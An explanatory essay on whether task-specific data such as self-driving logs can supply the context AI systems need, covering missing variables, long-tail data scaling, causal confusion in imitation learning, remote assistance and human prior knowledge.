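# Can task-specific data supply the context that AI needs to act in the world?

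## Task-specific data and external context

Many AI systems learn a task from records of people doing it. A driving system learns from logs of journeys, a robot arm from demonstrations, and a translation program from sentences paired with their translations. Some researchers think that enough of these records will contain everything the task requires. Others think a system also needs knowledge from elsewhere, such as text, video, a list of today's road closures or instructions from the person it works for. The answer affects how engineers build these systems, and some people use it to guess which jobs AI will master first.

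A self-driving car might come to a junction where the traffic light is dark. Its cameras would show the unlit lamps, the cars waiting on the other roads, a cyclist at the kerb and perhaps a police officer in the road, but little about why the light is out.

Driving logs can supply some of this context. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an open set of logs from Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis. Each training record lasts 20 seconds and holds video from eight cameras covering all sides of the car, the car's recent path, speed and acceleration, a simple route command, and the path the car took over the next five seconds. If enough such records came from junctions in California where the traffic lights were out, a system could learn that cars there stop, wait and cross in turn. This habit matches the advice in California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook*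 to stop as if the junction had stop signs in all directions. It does not carry over to London, where the rule, in The Highway Code's *Using the road (159 to 203)*, is to treat the junction as an unmarked one and proceed with great care.

The camera images and logs don't contain some of what a driver would want to know, such as whether one controller has failed or the whole district has lost power. If the district has lost power, the next twenty lights are probably dark too. California's emergency office, Cal OES, tells motorists in *When the Power is Off, Treat Signals as Stop Signs* to always follow the directions of emergency personnel. The cameras can capture an officer's raised hand, but not an order given over the radio ten minutes ago to keep a street clear for fire engines.

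Task-specific data are records of people or machines performing one task. External context is knowledge that bears on the right action but is missing from those records. Whether knowledge is external therefore depends on the records. For example, how Californian drivers behave at junctions where the traffic signals are out is external to a set of motorway logs, but not to a set that covers thousands of those junctions.

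External context consists of background knowledge and situational facts. Background knowledge is lasting and general, such as the knowledge that neighbouring traffic signals tend to fail together in a power cut, or that snowmen do not walk. A system can in principle learn it in advance, from a handbook or the web if not from logs. Situational facts are what is true here and now, or what a particular person or organisation wants. Nobody could have recorded last year that a district would lose power tonight, so a system has to observe such a fact, look it up or ask for it while it is running. For example, Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes the company's decision, after a power cut in San Francisco, to supply its cars with information about regional outages.

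Most situational facts are less dramatic. The most common one in driving is where the passenger wants to go. The Waymo records give no destination, so Xu and colleagues converted each car's path over the following ten seconds into one of three commands: go straight, go left or go right. This method requires a recording of what the car did next, so on a live trip somebody has to state where the car should go.

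### How a system acquires context

The plainest use of task records is imitation learning, which trains a system to copy the actions that people took in recorded situations. In driving, the system receives the images, the recent path and the route command, and outputs a path for the next few seconds. The training program compares this with the path in the log and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers in a neural network that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, so as to shrink the gap. Let o_i be what the car observed in record i, a_i the path it then took, and π_θ the network with weights θ. A simple version of training looks for the θ that minimises

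Σ_i ‖π_θ(o_i) − a_i‖².

Anything that influenced the driver but left no trace in o_i only adds noise to this sum. Suppose the cameras recorded the same scene on many nights, and drivers rightly waited on half of them, because of a police order, and crossed on the other half. The path with the smallest squared error lies midway between waiting and crossing, so the car would creep into the junction. Engineers can avoid this by having the network output several possible paths with a probability for each. A million more recordings would then make the estimate that drivers wait half the time more precise, but the network still couldn't determine whether a police order was in force on a given night.

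A log also contains only the path the driver took, with no ratings of the alternatives. Xu and colleagues had to add ratings from outside the log, so they had experts score three different five-second paths from 0 to 10 for selected moments.

Broad pretraining gives a model knowledge from beyond the task. Engineers first train the model on large, varied data, such as web text or video, and then on task records. This later training is called fine-tuning if it changes the pretrained model's weights. A model whose pretraining text included both the Californian handbook and the Highway Code could have learned both rules for dead signals, even if its driving logs contain neither. Engineers build vision-language-action models this way, pretraining them on images and text and then training them to output driving or robot actions. Xu and colleagues describe a "promise" in using the world knowledge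 of pretrained models for driving. They built their dataset partly because earlier ones consist mostly of ordinary driving and gave researchers no good way to test that promise.

In-context learning changes a system's behaviour by adding new information to its input at run time, without changing its weights. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, illustrates the need for this with a packing robot. The robot can already grasp every part, but it may still need a demonstration to learn the packing order, a memory of which parts are already in place, and contact feedback to handle a tight fit. The same visible scene can require different actions depending on this information, and better motor skill will not help the robot choose between them.

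Fine-tuning stores new evidence in the weights, while in-context learning keeps it in the input. Huang and colleagues point out that this affects how many resources a lesson takes, how long it lasts and how to reset it. Short-lived facts belong in the input, because a car's weights should not still reflect last December's power cut. Lasting knowledge can go in either place. For example, an engineer could fine-tune the car on the dead-signal rule or add the rule to the input each time the car crosses a border.

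Run-time information also has limits. According to Huang and colleagues, a model's use of context depends on the relationships it learned in training. A self-driving car whose training never linked power outage notices to driving may receive one and drive exactly as before. Even a car that has learned the link needs some knowledge of how outages affect traffic before the notice is of much use. Situational facts therefore do not replace background knowledge, and much of that knowledge is knowing which situational facts to look for.

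### Three claims about task data

People who argue over whether task data "lack context" are often making different claims. Some critics may mean that the data can never supply the context, while others may mean that the data could, but that this would take too many resources. A defender who dismisses the objection may accept either claim and mean only that a system can do the task well enough without that context.

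"Never" is close to true by definition for situational facts, but it is a very strong claim about background knowledge. The dark junction example already counts against it, since enough Californian logs would convey the Californian habit. In *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis raises a related doubt about text. He notes that people ground their understanding of language in their experience of the world, and he thinks it unclear whether any amount of text can make up for the lack of such experience. He wrote in the GPT-3 era, and his examples of that model's mistakes are now more dated than his question. His doubt also applies to broad pretraining, so web text may not fill every gap in the logs.

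Xu and colleagues ran an automated search for rare and difficult scenes through 6,391,012 miles of driving and kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. Human reviewers then threw out most of that, leaving roughly 0.03% of the original miles. Learning about rare situations this way takes a lot of driving, while a driver's handbook gives the rule for a dead traffic signal in one sentence. This comparison slightly overstates the handbook's advantage, since a sentence about stopping does not teach a car to judge when the driver opposite is about to go.

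Whether a system can do without the context depends on the standard it has to meet and the conditions it works in. Davis accepts that an AI program with no common sense can still be useful if people keep it within its speciality, give it only inputs that it can handle, and avoid or catch its grotesque errors. Operators of automated vehicles do something similar when they define an operating domain, meaning the places, roads, weather and hours in which they let the vehicle drive. A car that stops at every unlit traffic light and calls a human when in doubt might do well enough with almost no representation of what a power cut is. But the people who define the domain and answer the calls are then supplying the context.

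Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence about another. If a fleet drives well for a year without general knowledge, the job on those streets did not require that knowledge, but this doesn't show that the logs contained it. Similarly, a fleet that stalls in a power cut was missing something that night, but we can't tell from the stall alone whether more logs would have supplied it, or how much they would have cost.

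In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1972) objected to inferring that a task is impossible because it is impractical. He criticised this inference in Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's case against machine translation and in Jerrold Katz and Jerry Fodor's work on the theory of meaning. Katz and Fodor had argued that nobody could seriously hope to systematise everything speakers know about the world, and had concluded that a complete theory of how a sentence's setting fixes its meaning was impossible. Dreyfus replied that this does not follow, because if the setting consists of facts, a large enough store with clever enough retrieval might one day hold them. Proving impossibility would require showing that the setting does not consist of facts, which he believed he could do.

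### Dreyfus on the background of skilled action

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticized the AI of his day, in which programmers wrote facts and rules into the machine by hand. His argument starts with the problem of deciding which facts are relevant. In an example from the philosopher Charles Taylor, a man who bets on horses reads in the obituaries that a jockey's mother has died. He knows that this jockey takes such things hard, so for once he bets against the form. A machine with a complete file on the jockey would store both this fact and the news that the jockey's second cousin has become dogcatcher in another city. It would have to work out the likely consequences of each before it could set either aside.

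A machine that used its situation to decide which facts are relevant would first have to recognise that situation from other facts. Any fact might matter, including the number of people present, the temperature and the day of the week. To select among these, the machine would have to recognise a broader situation, and to recognise that, a still broader one. The series could end only in something like the human way of life as a whole. Dreyfus held that nobody can write this down as a list, because people never encounter neutral facts from which to compile one. Their needs and purposes have already determined what they notice. He borrowed an example from Martin Heidegger, a car's direction indicator, whose whole meaning comes from the practice of driving among other road users.

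For Dreyfus, the background of skilled action is not a body of information, however large, and he would have objected to the phrase "background knowledge" if it implied otherwise.

Dreyfus saw one possible solution. Babies are born with fixed responses to a few things that matter for survival, such as nipples and smiles. A programmer might build similar responses into a computer and let it learn the rest. But Dreyfus noted that nobody in AI was working on this, and that it was unclear how a child gets from fixed responses to an adult's flexible sense of a situation.

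The complaint that nobody was trying no longer holds, at least for learning in general. Davis credits most of AI's successes over two decades to machine learning on large datasets. Few of those systems start with anything like an infant's reflexes, but learning from data still weakens the argument, because the regress arises when a programmer must state in advance which facts count, and in imitation learning nobody states this. Training strengthens the influence of whatever in the scene helps predict the driver's path and weakens the influence of the rest, so the driver's sense of what matters shapes the weights. Pretraining on text extends this process beyond the task, because the people who wrote the text had the needs and purposes that Dreyfus thought a machine would lack.

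This only partly answers Dreyfus, because what is relevant in a set of records may not be relevant in the world. Davis describes a dataset of sentence pairs in which a program has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Programs did respectably on it, and observers took that as progress towards understanding the logic of texts. Researchers then found that a program could classify the pairs with fair accuracy from the second sentence alone. The crowd workers who wrote those sentences had developed habits, such as adding a negation to produce a contradiction. A program could therefore score well by learning these habits, and more pairs from the same workers would not have fixed this problem.

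## Why more data from the same task can fall short

More records of a task may not help because of crowd workers' habits, or because the records can leave out a fact on which the right action depends or contain it in too few examples to learn from. These problems need different remedies, but they are easy to confuse because in each case a system trained on many records still makes mistakes. A clue in the camera image, a simulator or a decision to stop and call for help will each deal with some of the problems but not others.

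### A missing variable

Let O be what a system observes before it acts. For each possible observation o, let P(a | o) be the probability that a is the right action. A system that observes o can do no better than pick the action with the highest probability, and it will then be wrong with probability 1 − max_a P(a | o). Averaging this over all observations gives the lowest error that any system can reach from O alone:

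lowest error = Σ_o P(o) · [1 − max_a P(a | o)].

The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any system can achieve on a task from the inputs it is given. It does not depend on the number of training records, so more records can bring a system closer to it but cannot lower it.

In an invented example, a car approaches a junction where the traffic signal is dark, and it can either stay on its route or turn off onto a parallel road. In 70% of such cases the whole district has lost power, so the parallel road is dark too and the car should stay on its route. In the other 30% only this signal has failed, and the car should turn off. If the two cases look the same to the cameras, the best policy is always to stay, which is wrong 30% of the time. A system that copied the mix of choices in its logs, staying at random 70% of the time, would be wrong in 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of cases. If the car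 received a message identifying which case it was in, and could use it, the error would fall to zero.

When some mistakes are worse than others, the floor is a minimum average loss rather than a minimum error rate. If staying is wrong 30% of the time and loses ten minutes when it is, while turning off is wrong the other 70% and loses two, then always staying loses 3 minutes on average and always turning off loses 1.4. Turning off is the better policy even though it is wrong more often.

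Researchers have estimated a similar floor for language models. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the DeepMind paper on the Chinchilla model, fitted this formula to the models' average loss in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word):

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. At a trillion tokens the last term is about 0.18, and at ten trillion it is about 0.09. The 1.69 is an estimate of the uncertainty that would remain for a perfect predictor, because the preceding text does not settle what the writer will put next.

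Adding a variable Z to the observation never raises the floor, since a system can ignore Z. Adding Z lowers the floor only if Z sometimes changes which action is best.

Defenders of task data can fairly reply that observations often contain proxies for the missing variable. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, an essay by Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, describes a person standing with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross, then drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". A camera can't record the worker's authority over traffic, but it may record a high-visibility jacket, nearby roadworks, or the foot of the pole resting on the road. Any one of these clues can fail, for example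 if the roadworks are round a corner, but together they might settle most cases.

A proxy can greatly reduce the car's errors at the dark junction. Suppose nearby shop windows are dark in 90% of district outages and in 10% of single-signal failures. The car can now stay when the windows are dark and turn off when they are lit. It errs when the windows are dark and only the signal has failed (0.3 × 0.1 = 3% of cases), and when they are lit and the district is out (0.7 × 0.1 = 7%). The error falls from 30% to 10%. More logs would help here because a system needs examples to learn that shop windows matter.

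Proxies can make up for a missing variable to the extent that the variable leaves traces. A passenger's destination leaves hardly any before the trip begins. An order to keep a street clear leaves some if officers have put out cones, but none if they have only spoken over the radio. A proxy must also keep its meaning. Dark shop windows can suggest a power cut, but at three in the morning nearly all of them are dark whether or not the power is on.

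### The long tail

Sometimes the observation contains what the system needs, but records of that kind of event are scarce. Koopman compares this to learning about a lottery from a million purchased tickets. The sample would probably contain no grand prize or million-dollar prize, though these matter most to ticket buyers. He regards severe crashes as similarly rare and important. Driving has a long tail, meaning many kinds of event that are each rare but together common, so an operator can't dismiss them just because each is unlikely.

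The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's, gives a way to measure how much of the tail a log is missing:

chance that the next event is of an unseen kind ≈ kinds that occurred exactly once / all events in the log.

If a log holds 1,000,000 events and 5,000 kinds occur in it just once, the estimated probability that the next event will be of a kind missing from the log is 0.5%. If an engineer removed one event at random and looked for another of the same kind in the rest of the log, the search would fail only if the event was one of those 5,000, which has a probability of 0.5%. The next event on the road has nearly the same chance of having no match in the log. A fleet that met 10,000 events a day would meet about 50 a day of kinds that its log lacks.

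The estimate can be made without guessing how many kinds exist, but someone has to decide what counts as a kind. It also assumes that future events come from the same source as past ones, which stops being true when a fleet moves to a new city.

How fast the unseen share falls depends on the shape of the tail. Suppose the k-th most common kind has a probability proportional to k^−s, with s greater than 1. After n events, the log will usually contain the kinds with a probability above roughly 1/n and lack the others. Setting k^−s equal to 1/n puts the boundary at about k = n^(1/s). The combined probability of all kinds beyond rank k is proportional to k^(1−s), so

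unseen share ∝ n^(−(s−1)/s).

At s = 2, the unseen share falls as 1/√n, so cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as much data. The fleet with a million events and an unseen share of 0.5% would need 100 million events to reach 0.05%, and ten billion to reach 0.005%.

Hutter (2021) derived this rate in *Learning Curve Theory* for a toy learner that memorises every example and fails on anything new. He also showed that the rate does not apply if there are only m kinds, all equally likely. The error then falls roughly as e^(−n/m), which is very fast once n passes m. The slow curve requires an endless supply of new kinds. Hutter tested the idea on the first 20,469 words of a book, where more than half of the distinct words appear only once. The error followed the power law fairly well at first, then fell faster because the sample's vocabulary is finite.

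Hutter calls his model "totally unrealistic" as a picture of deep learning, but he believes it captures a real reason why learning is slow. Its main omission is generalisation. A self-driving car that has never encountered a sofa on the motorway may still brake for one if it has learned to brake for large objects. The share of events that cause failures may therefore be much smaller than the share that are unseen.

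Later theory partly supports the link between rare kinds and slow learning. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, assumed power-law word frequencies in a simple language model of limited width, and their predicted curves closely matched results on two sets of real text. But *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports power-law improvement in models trained on random walks over graphs, even when the data had no power-law correlations. So a slow learning curve alone is weak evidence that a task has a long tail.

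### Mobileye's argument about noise

A learner that only memorises has to wait until a rare event turns up. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, argue that a neural network may have to wait much longer, because ordinary driving interferes with what it learns from rare events. Shashua is chief executive and Shalev-Shwartz chief technology officer of Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems.

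They start from the observation that a driver often has several correct options, such as merging now or a moment later, but the log shows only the one the driver took. In their mathematical model, 90% of the examples are of one common type with two equally correct labels. The rest belong to many rare types, each with a single correct label, and their frequencies follow the power law above. The network trains by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights slightly after each example.

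A rare type with probability p appears about pT times in T training steps. Each appearance pushes the relevant weight in the same direction, so the signal grows as pT. The common examples push this weight too, at random, depending on which of the two correct labels happened to come up. These pushes average out to zero, but like the steps of a random walk they leave a remainder, which grows as √(T/d), where d is the number of input dimensions. The ratio of signal to noise is then p√(Td). The network learns the rare type reliably only when this ratio reaches about 1, which requires

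T ≳ 1 / (d · p²).

When an event becomes half as frequent, a memorising learner takes twice as long to encounter it, but this network takes four times as long to learn it. Combined with the power law for rare types, the bound gives an error that falls as T^(−(s−1)/(2s)). This exponent is half that of the memorising learner, so the network's error falls more slowly.

| Tail exponent s | Data for a tenfold cut, Hutter's memorising learner | Data for a tenfold cut, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's network |
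|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 32 times | 1,000 times |
| 2 | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 1.25 | 100,000 times | 10 billion times |

The mechanism is plausible, and driving logs have the features it needs. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses an Nvidia dataset from more than 10 countries, and 91.8% of the selected data is lane keeping. But Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua claim more than the model supports. They write of "fundamental information-theoretic limits", though their bound concerns one training method on a network with a single hidden layer. Hutter also studied noisy labels, using a learner that kept a separate tally for each kind of example. Noise in common kinds therefore could not disturb what the learner had stored about rare ones, and the power-law term from the tail kept its exponent. The records contain the information, but the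 network is slow to extract it because examples of different kinds share weights.

If a kind is more common than about one in d, where d is the number of dimensions, the bound 1/(d · p²) is smaller than 1/p, the time it takes for the kind to turn up once, so the noise does not lengthen the wait. With 10,000 dimensions, the noise would affect only kinds rarer than one in 10,000. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture, but do not prove, that deeper networks would do worse than their model.

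Their most striking number, that a hundredfold cut in error would need 10^20 times the data, relies on a data exponent below 0.1, which they wrongly attribute to the Chinchilla paper. The exponent in that paper is 0.28, as the formula above shows, so a hundredfold cut in the reducible part of the loss takes about 10^7 times the data. The exponent they use is close to the 0.095 in an older fit by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. A fleet that already has a large log still couldn't collect ten million times as much data, so the correction weakens their argument but doesn't overturn it.

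Mobileye has a commercial interest in the conclusion. According to its *Diagnosing the Long Tail*, the company made the argument when it unveiled Meteor and Genario, two tools meant to find and produce rare training cases. In *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, a presentation for investors, the same two executives contrast Mobileye's approach with Tesla's end-to-end approach, in which a single network goes from camera images to driving actions. But they did not invent the position to sell the tools. *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2016) had already described cases where end-to-end training needs exponentially more examples than a system built from separately trained modules.

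### Measured curves and targeted data

Progress is also slow in driving, though the measurements are less extreme than 10^20. In *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained models on between 10,000 and 4 million demonstrations, with about 30,000 hours in the largest set. They first ran an open-loop test, which compares a model's proposed path with the path in a recording. The average distance between the two fell in proportion to X^−0.188, where X is the number of demonstrations. At that rate, doubling the data cuts the distance by about 12%, and halving the distance takes 40 times the data.

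Zheng and colleagues then ran a closed-loop test, in which the system's actions change what happens next, on 100 reconstructed scenes. Scores for route-following and efficiency kept improving with more demonstrations. Safety and comfort scores rose quickly, but their improvement slowed somewhere between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations, and the traffic-rule score rose unevenly. The total score did not follow a power law. They caution that they had not fully matched the two test settings, so part of the difference in results may come from the tests themselves.

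The same study provides good evidence for selecting data carefully rather than just collecting more. The researchers picked two types of scenario in which their model did badly and added demonstrations of each, while holding the total amount of data constant. Doubling these demonstrations cut the error on those scenarios by 9.7% to 16.9%, and quadrupling them cut it by 22.8% to 32.9%. This took only hundreds or thousands of extra demonstrations, whereas a similar gain would take millions more on the general curve. However, the researchers tested only two scenario types, and the model's poor starting results on them may have left unusual room for improvement.

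A simulator can make a rare event as common as engineers like. By Mobileye's own bound, raising an event's share of the training data from one in 10,000 to one in 100 cuts the number of steps needed by a factor of 10,000. TechTime's *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* describes how Mobileye uses simulation for reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and training strengthens those that lead to good results. Several simulated road users are trained together so the system can learn how its decisions affect other drivers. Waymo also generates simulated driving.

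Meteor automates the search for rare cases. As Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Driving The Long Tail*, describe it, the tool examines a failure of the current driving model and proposes a cause in words, for instance that the model overlooks pedestrians whose legs or heads are hidden. It then searches millions of hours of driving for similar scenes and checks whether the model fails on those as well. If it does, the scenes go into training, along with generated video where real footage runs short. The objective is to minimise the average error in the worst scenario that the tool can name:

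min_θ max_s E_(x,y)∼G(s) [ℓ(f_θ(x), y)],

where s is a scenario, G(s) produces variations of it, and ℓ measures the error of the driving model f with weights θ. Taking the average within each scenario stops one mislabelled image from dominating the training.

Simulation and targeted search therefore address the long-tail problem, at least for events that a person or a system can identify. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call the tail "enumerable" with the right tools. Koopman thinks the number of edge cases is effectively infinite, because ordinary things combine in so many ways and local customs and events change what a driver should do. His examples include families walking to worship on Friday evenings and students running across a busy road just before lectures start. Meteor's loop begins with failures on the training set, so it has no obvious way to include an event missing from Mobileye's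 records unless a person thinks of it. Koopman also warns that training on a known edge case does not always fix the problem, and suspects that end-to-end systems make unwanted behavior harder to remove.

The realism of a simulated flood depends on what its makers know about water on roads, or on what the generator's training data contains about it. If that information comes from physics or general video, the simulator brings in external context, and its success would not show that driving logs were enough. Simulation also does not supply a missing variable. A car can learn from a thousand simulated power cuts what to do in a district outage, but not whether one is happening tonight.

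### Copying the wrong cue

A system can also fail even when its observations contain everything it needs and the relevant events are common. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns when to brake from recorded images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can fit the recordings well by braking when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking. On the road, the network never starts to brake, because the light stays off until the car brakes. A network trained with the dashboard masked out has to respond to a pedestrian in the road, and it drives well.

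Suppose a driving log contains ten records a second, and in one minute the driver brakes and releases the pedal twice. The action changes at only four of the 600 records. A network that takes this shortcut and repeats the previous action would be right in the other 596, or 99.3%, without using the view through the windscreen. Its four errors would all fall where the driver had to decide to brake or release the pedal.

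De Haan and colleagues tested the effect on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. They trained two sets of learners on the same demonstrations with the same kind of network, but added the expert's previous action to the observations of only one set. In the Atari games, a small symbol on the screen showed this action. The learners that saw the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or never did. In *Pong*, the learner that saw the previous action predicted the expert's moves better in demonstrations it had not trained on, but played the game worse.

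They also reproduce a result from Dequan Wang and colleagues in a realistic driving game. A network that received the car's past positions predicted the recorded driving better than one that did not, with a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989 (lower is better). When the networks drove, the one that received past positions covered little more than half the distance the other did and averaged 6.49 collisions against 3.38, though the collision counts varied widely.

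The earlier point that an extra variable can never raise the error floor holds as long as the system meets the same distribution of observations it was trained on. In imitation learning, that distribution can change, because the expert's actions produce the observations during training and the system's own actions produce them afterwards. The brake light predicts braking only while someone else is deciding when to brake. Testing on unused recordings doesn't reveal the problem, since the expert produced those too.

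*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) uses the term "copycat problem" for the version in which a system repeats the previous action. Its remedy uses only recordings, with no trial driving during training, but it depends on the researchers already knowing that the previous action is the misleading cue. Naumann and colleagues took a blunter approach and left the past out of their Nvidia model, because it can "overwhelmingly indicate future states". They kept the car's current acceleration as an input, though this also gives some indication of whether the driver is already braking. Leaving out history can also remove useful information, since a cyclist who was visible a second ago may now be behind a van.

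As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose intervention, which here means acting and seeing what follows. If an observation has n features, 2^n sets of features might cause the expert's action. The researchers trained one network to work with any of these sets by hiding features at random and indicating in its input which ones remained. They then ran the network with different sets and recorded the score for each run. A set that included the brake light but not the pedestrian would score badly, however well it fitted the demonstrations. The researchers then used a simple regression on the scores to estimate which features to keep.

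On the two control tasks, this recovered most of the lost performance after tens of trial runs. It also helped in all three Atari games, and in *Pong* and *UpNDown* it matched a learner that never had the misleading symbol. In a second version, the researchers asked an expert what to do in situations where different sets of features led to different actions. That worked on the control tasks but not on Atari. They tested their solution only in simplified settings, with a cue they planted themselves. Trying out wrong theories of braking in a real car would be unsafe in traffic.

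*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that relies on being able to choose the state in which a run begins. This choice helps reveal which features influence the expert and which merely go along with the expert's actions, without questioning an expert or using a score. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the method never hides a feature that influences the expert, and demonstrates the method on two simple control tasks.

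Reinforcement learning in a simulator addresses the problem in much the same way, because a car that waits for its own brake light before braking will hit the simulated pedestrian and score badly. So simulation helps with both wrong cues and rare events. More demonstrations help less reliably. They sometimes closed the gap in experiments by de Haan and colleagues, but further recordings of the same kind contain the same misleading brake light.

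It is unclear how much this affects large driving systems. Zheng and colleagues suggest causal confusion as a reason for their model's uneven record on traffic rules, but did not test that explanation separately. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua mention systems that decide whether to stop or go based on what surrounding cars are doing. That cue is a useful proxy because other drivers may have seen an officer the system cannot see. A system that relies on it will do well in traffic but may do badly when it reaches a dark junction with no other cars around.

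### Stopping instead of understanding

A car can also stop somewhere safe and call a person when it is in doubt. Suppose that, at the dark junction, a call is a tenth as bad as a wrong choice. The car should then call whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 10%. With dark shop windows, the chance that staying is wrong is 0.03 / 0.66, or about 5%, so it stays. With lit windows, the chance that turning off is wrong is 0.07 / 0.34, or about 21%, so it calls. It calls in 34% of cases and, assuming the person knows the answer, makes a wrong choice in 3% instead of 10%.

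This addresses the missing-variable problem well, because the person can look up the outage. Koopman calls current robotaxi services a hybrid of computer and human driver. In his view, companies that use remote assistants have in effect conceded that they cannot train for every edge case. He thinks it will take at least a decade to catch enough edge cases to make the remaining risk acceptable, if that is possible at all.

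Koopman points out that a self-driving car's remote assistant may need to know what happened before the car called for help, such as whether it passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back. Learning this can take tens of seconds while traffic keeps moving, and assistants make mistakes that the car can't correct. A power cut can also make many cars call at once, when the company has only enough staff to help a few.

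For the long tail, stopping works only if the car detects that it can't handle the situation. The calculation above used known probabilities, but a car has no records from which to estimate them for a kind of event it has never met. Koopman calls knowing when to ask for help a huge technical challenge, because machine learning tends to be overconfident in these cases. Stopping helps least when the network has learned the wrong cue. A network that has learned to brake only when the brake light is on can approach a pedestrian while the light is off and have high confidence that it doesn't need to stop or call for help.

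## Why a teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours

A teenager who passes a driving test has practised for only a few dozen hours and has never encountered most of the rare events that worry Koopman. Dwarkesh Patel estimates about 20 hours in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), and the AI researcher Steven Byrnes says 30. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Waymo studies driving models using a dataset of about 500,000 hours, 25,000 times Patel's figure.

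One explanation for this gap in sample efficiency is that the teenager already has years of background knowledge and needs the lessons only to learn how to apply it. Another is that a brain learns more than a neural network does from the same data. If background knowledge explains the gap, broad pretraining could replace most of the driving logs. But if brains learn more from the same data, a network with the teenager's background knowledge would still need far more practice.

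Some of the gap exists because "able to drive" is a lower standard for a teenager than for a robotaxi. New drivers crash more often than experienced ones, and twenty hours of driving can't show whether anyone avoids the kind of crash that happens once in millions of miles. The teenager also benefits from roads, signs and rules that engineers have spent a century fitting to human eyes and reactions.

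### What the teenager already knows

Samuel Knoche argued in 2026 that most of the gap disappears on closer inspection, comparing driving lessons to fine-tuning after roughly two decades of pretraining. Before the first lesson, a teenager can recognise a cyclist at dusk, judge how fast a van is approaching and guess that a child may follow a ball into the road. A network that starts from random weights has to learn all this from driving logs. Knoche also attributes some of the gap to the brain's size and its apparent ability to learn from imagined events.

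Someone who is awake for 16 hours a day has been awake for about 93,000 hours by the age of 16. Waymo's dataset is only about five times as long. This comparison favours the network, since few of those 93,000 hours involved roads. It may also leave out some of Waymo's data, because the models in that study predict and plan movement, and the cars presumably needed other data to learn to recognise what is around them.

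Video game experiments give better evidence that prior knowledge speeds up learning, because researchers can remove the knowledge and measure the effect. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a game in which the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. They redrew it in several ways without changing the rules or the shortest route. A different group of 120 people played each version without instructions.

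| What players could no longer rely on | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Nothing (original game) | 1.8 minutes |
| Recognising the objects, now drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 minutes |
| Seeing which surfaces they could walk on or climb | 4.7 minutes |
| The usual meaning of the pictures, with enemies drawn as coins and ladders as fire | 6.1 minutes |
| Seeing usable surfaces, and similar surfaces looking alike | 7.6 minutes |
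| Recognising the objects, and telling where there was an object at all | 7.7 minutes |
| All of these visual cues | 20 minutes |

Nearly everyone fetched the key first in the original game, but only 42 of the 120 players did so when the objects were plain blocks. With all the cues hidden, players moved around almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game.

To check whether the redrawn games were simply harder to see, Dubey and colleagues ran a reinforcement learning agent on similar versions of a smaller game. Hiding what the objects were, where they were or which surfaces were usable made no significant difference to the agent, which started with no knowledge of these things. But it took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its type of network has a built-in tendency to treat similar patterns alike.

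The experiment supports Knoche, but it doesn't explain the whole gap. Players pressed about 3,000 keys a minute in an earlier trial, so 20 minutes is roughly 60,000 key presses. The agent needed about 4 million on the smaller game. People who had lost most of their visual knowledge were still more than 60 times as efficient, but they still knew, for example, that things fall, that the left arrow moves a character left and that a game has a goal. The agent also used an algorithm from 2017. Knoche points to EfficientZero V2, a later program that learns a model of each game and uses it to plan. After about two hours of play, it beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games, but it scored only about 100 on *Private Eye*, where the human score is about 70,000.

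Prior knowledge can also hurt. In another small game, Dubey and colleagues showed players a robot and a princess and hid rewards in the empty space. People went straight to the princess, which ended the game, and an agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### Building the knowledge into a program

If people learn quickly because of what they already know, a program with similar knowledge should also learn quickly. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) tested this with a program called EMPA on 90 simple video games. EMPA starts by assuming that the world consists of objects, that some chase or avoid others, and that nothing else happens to them without contact. It allows for 14 effects of contact, such as destroying an object or picking it up, and assumes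 that the player wins or loses when the number of some kind of object reaches zero.

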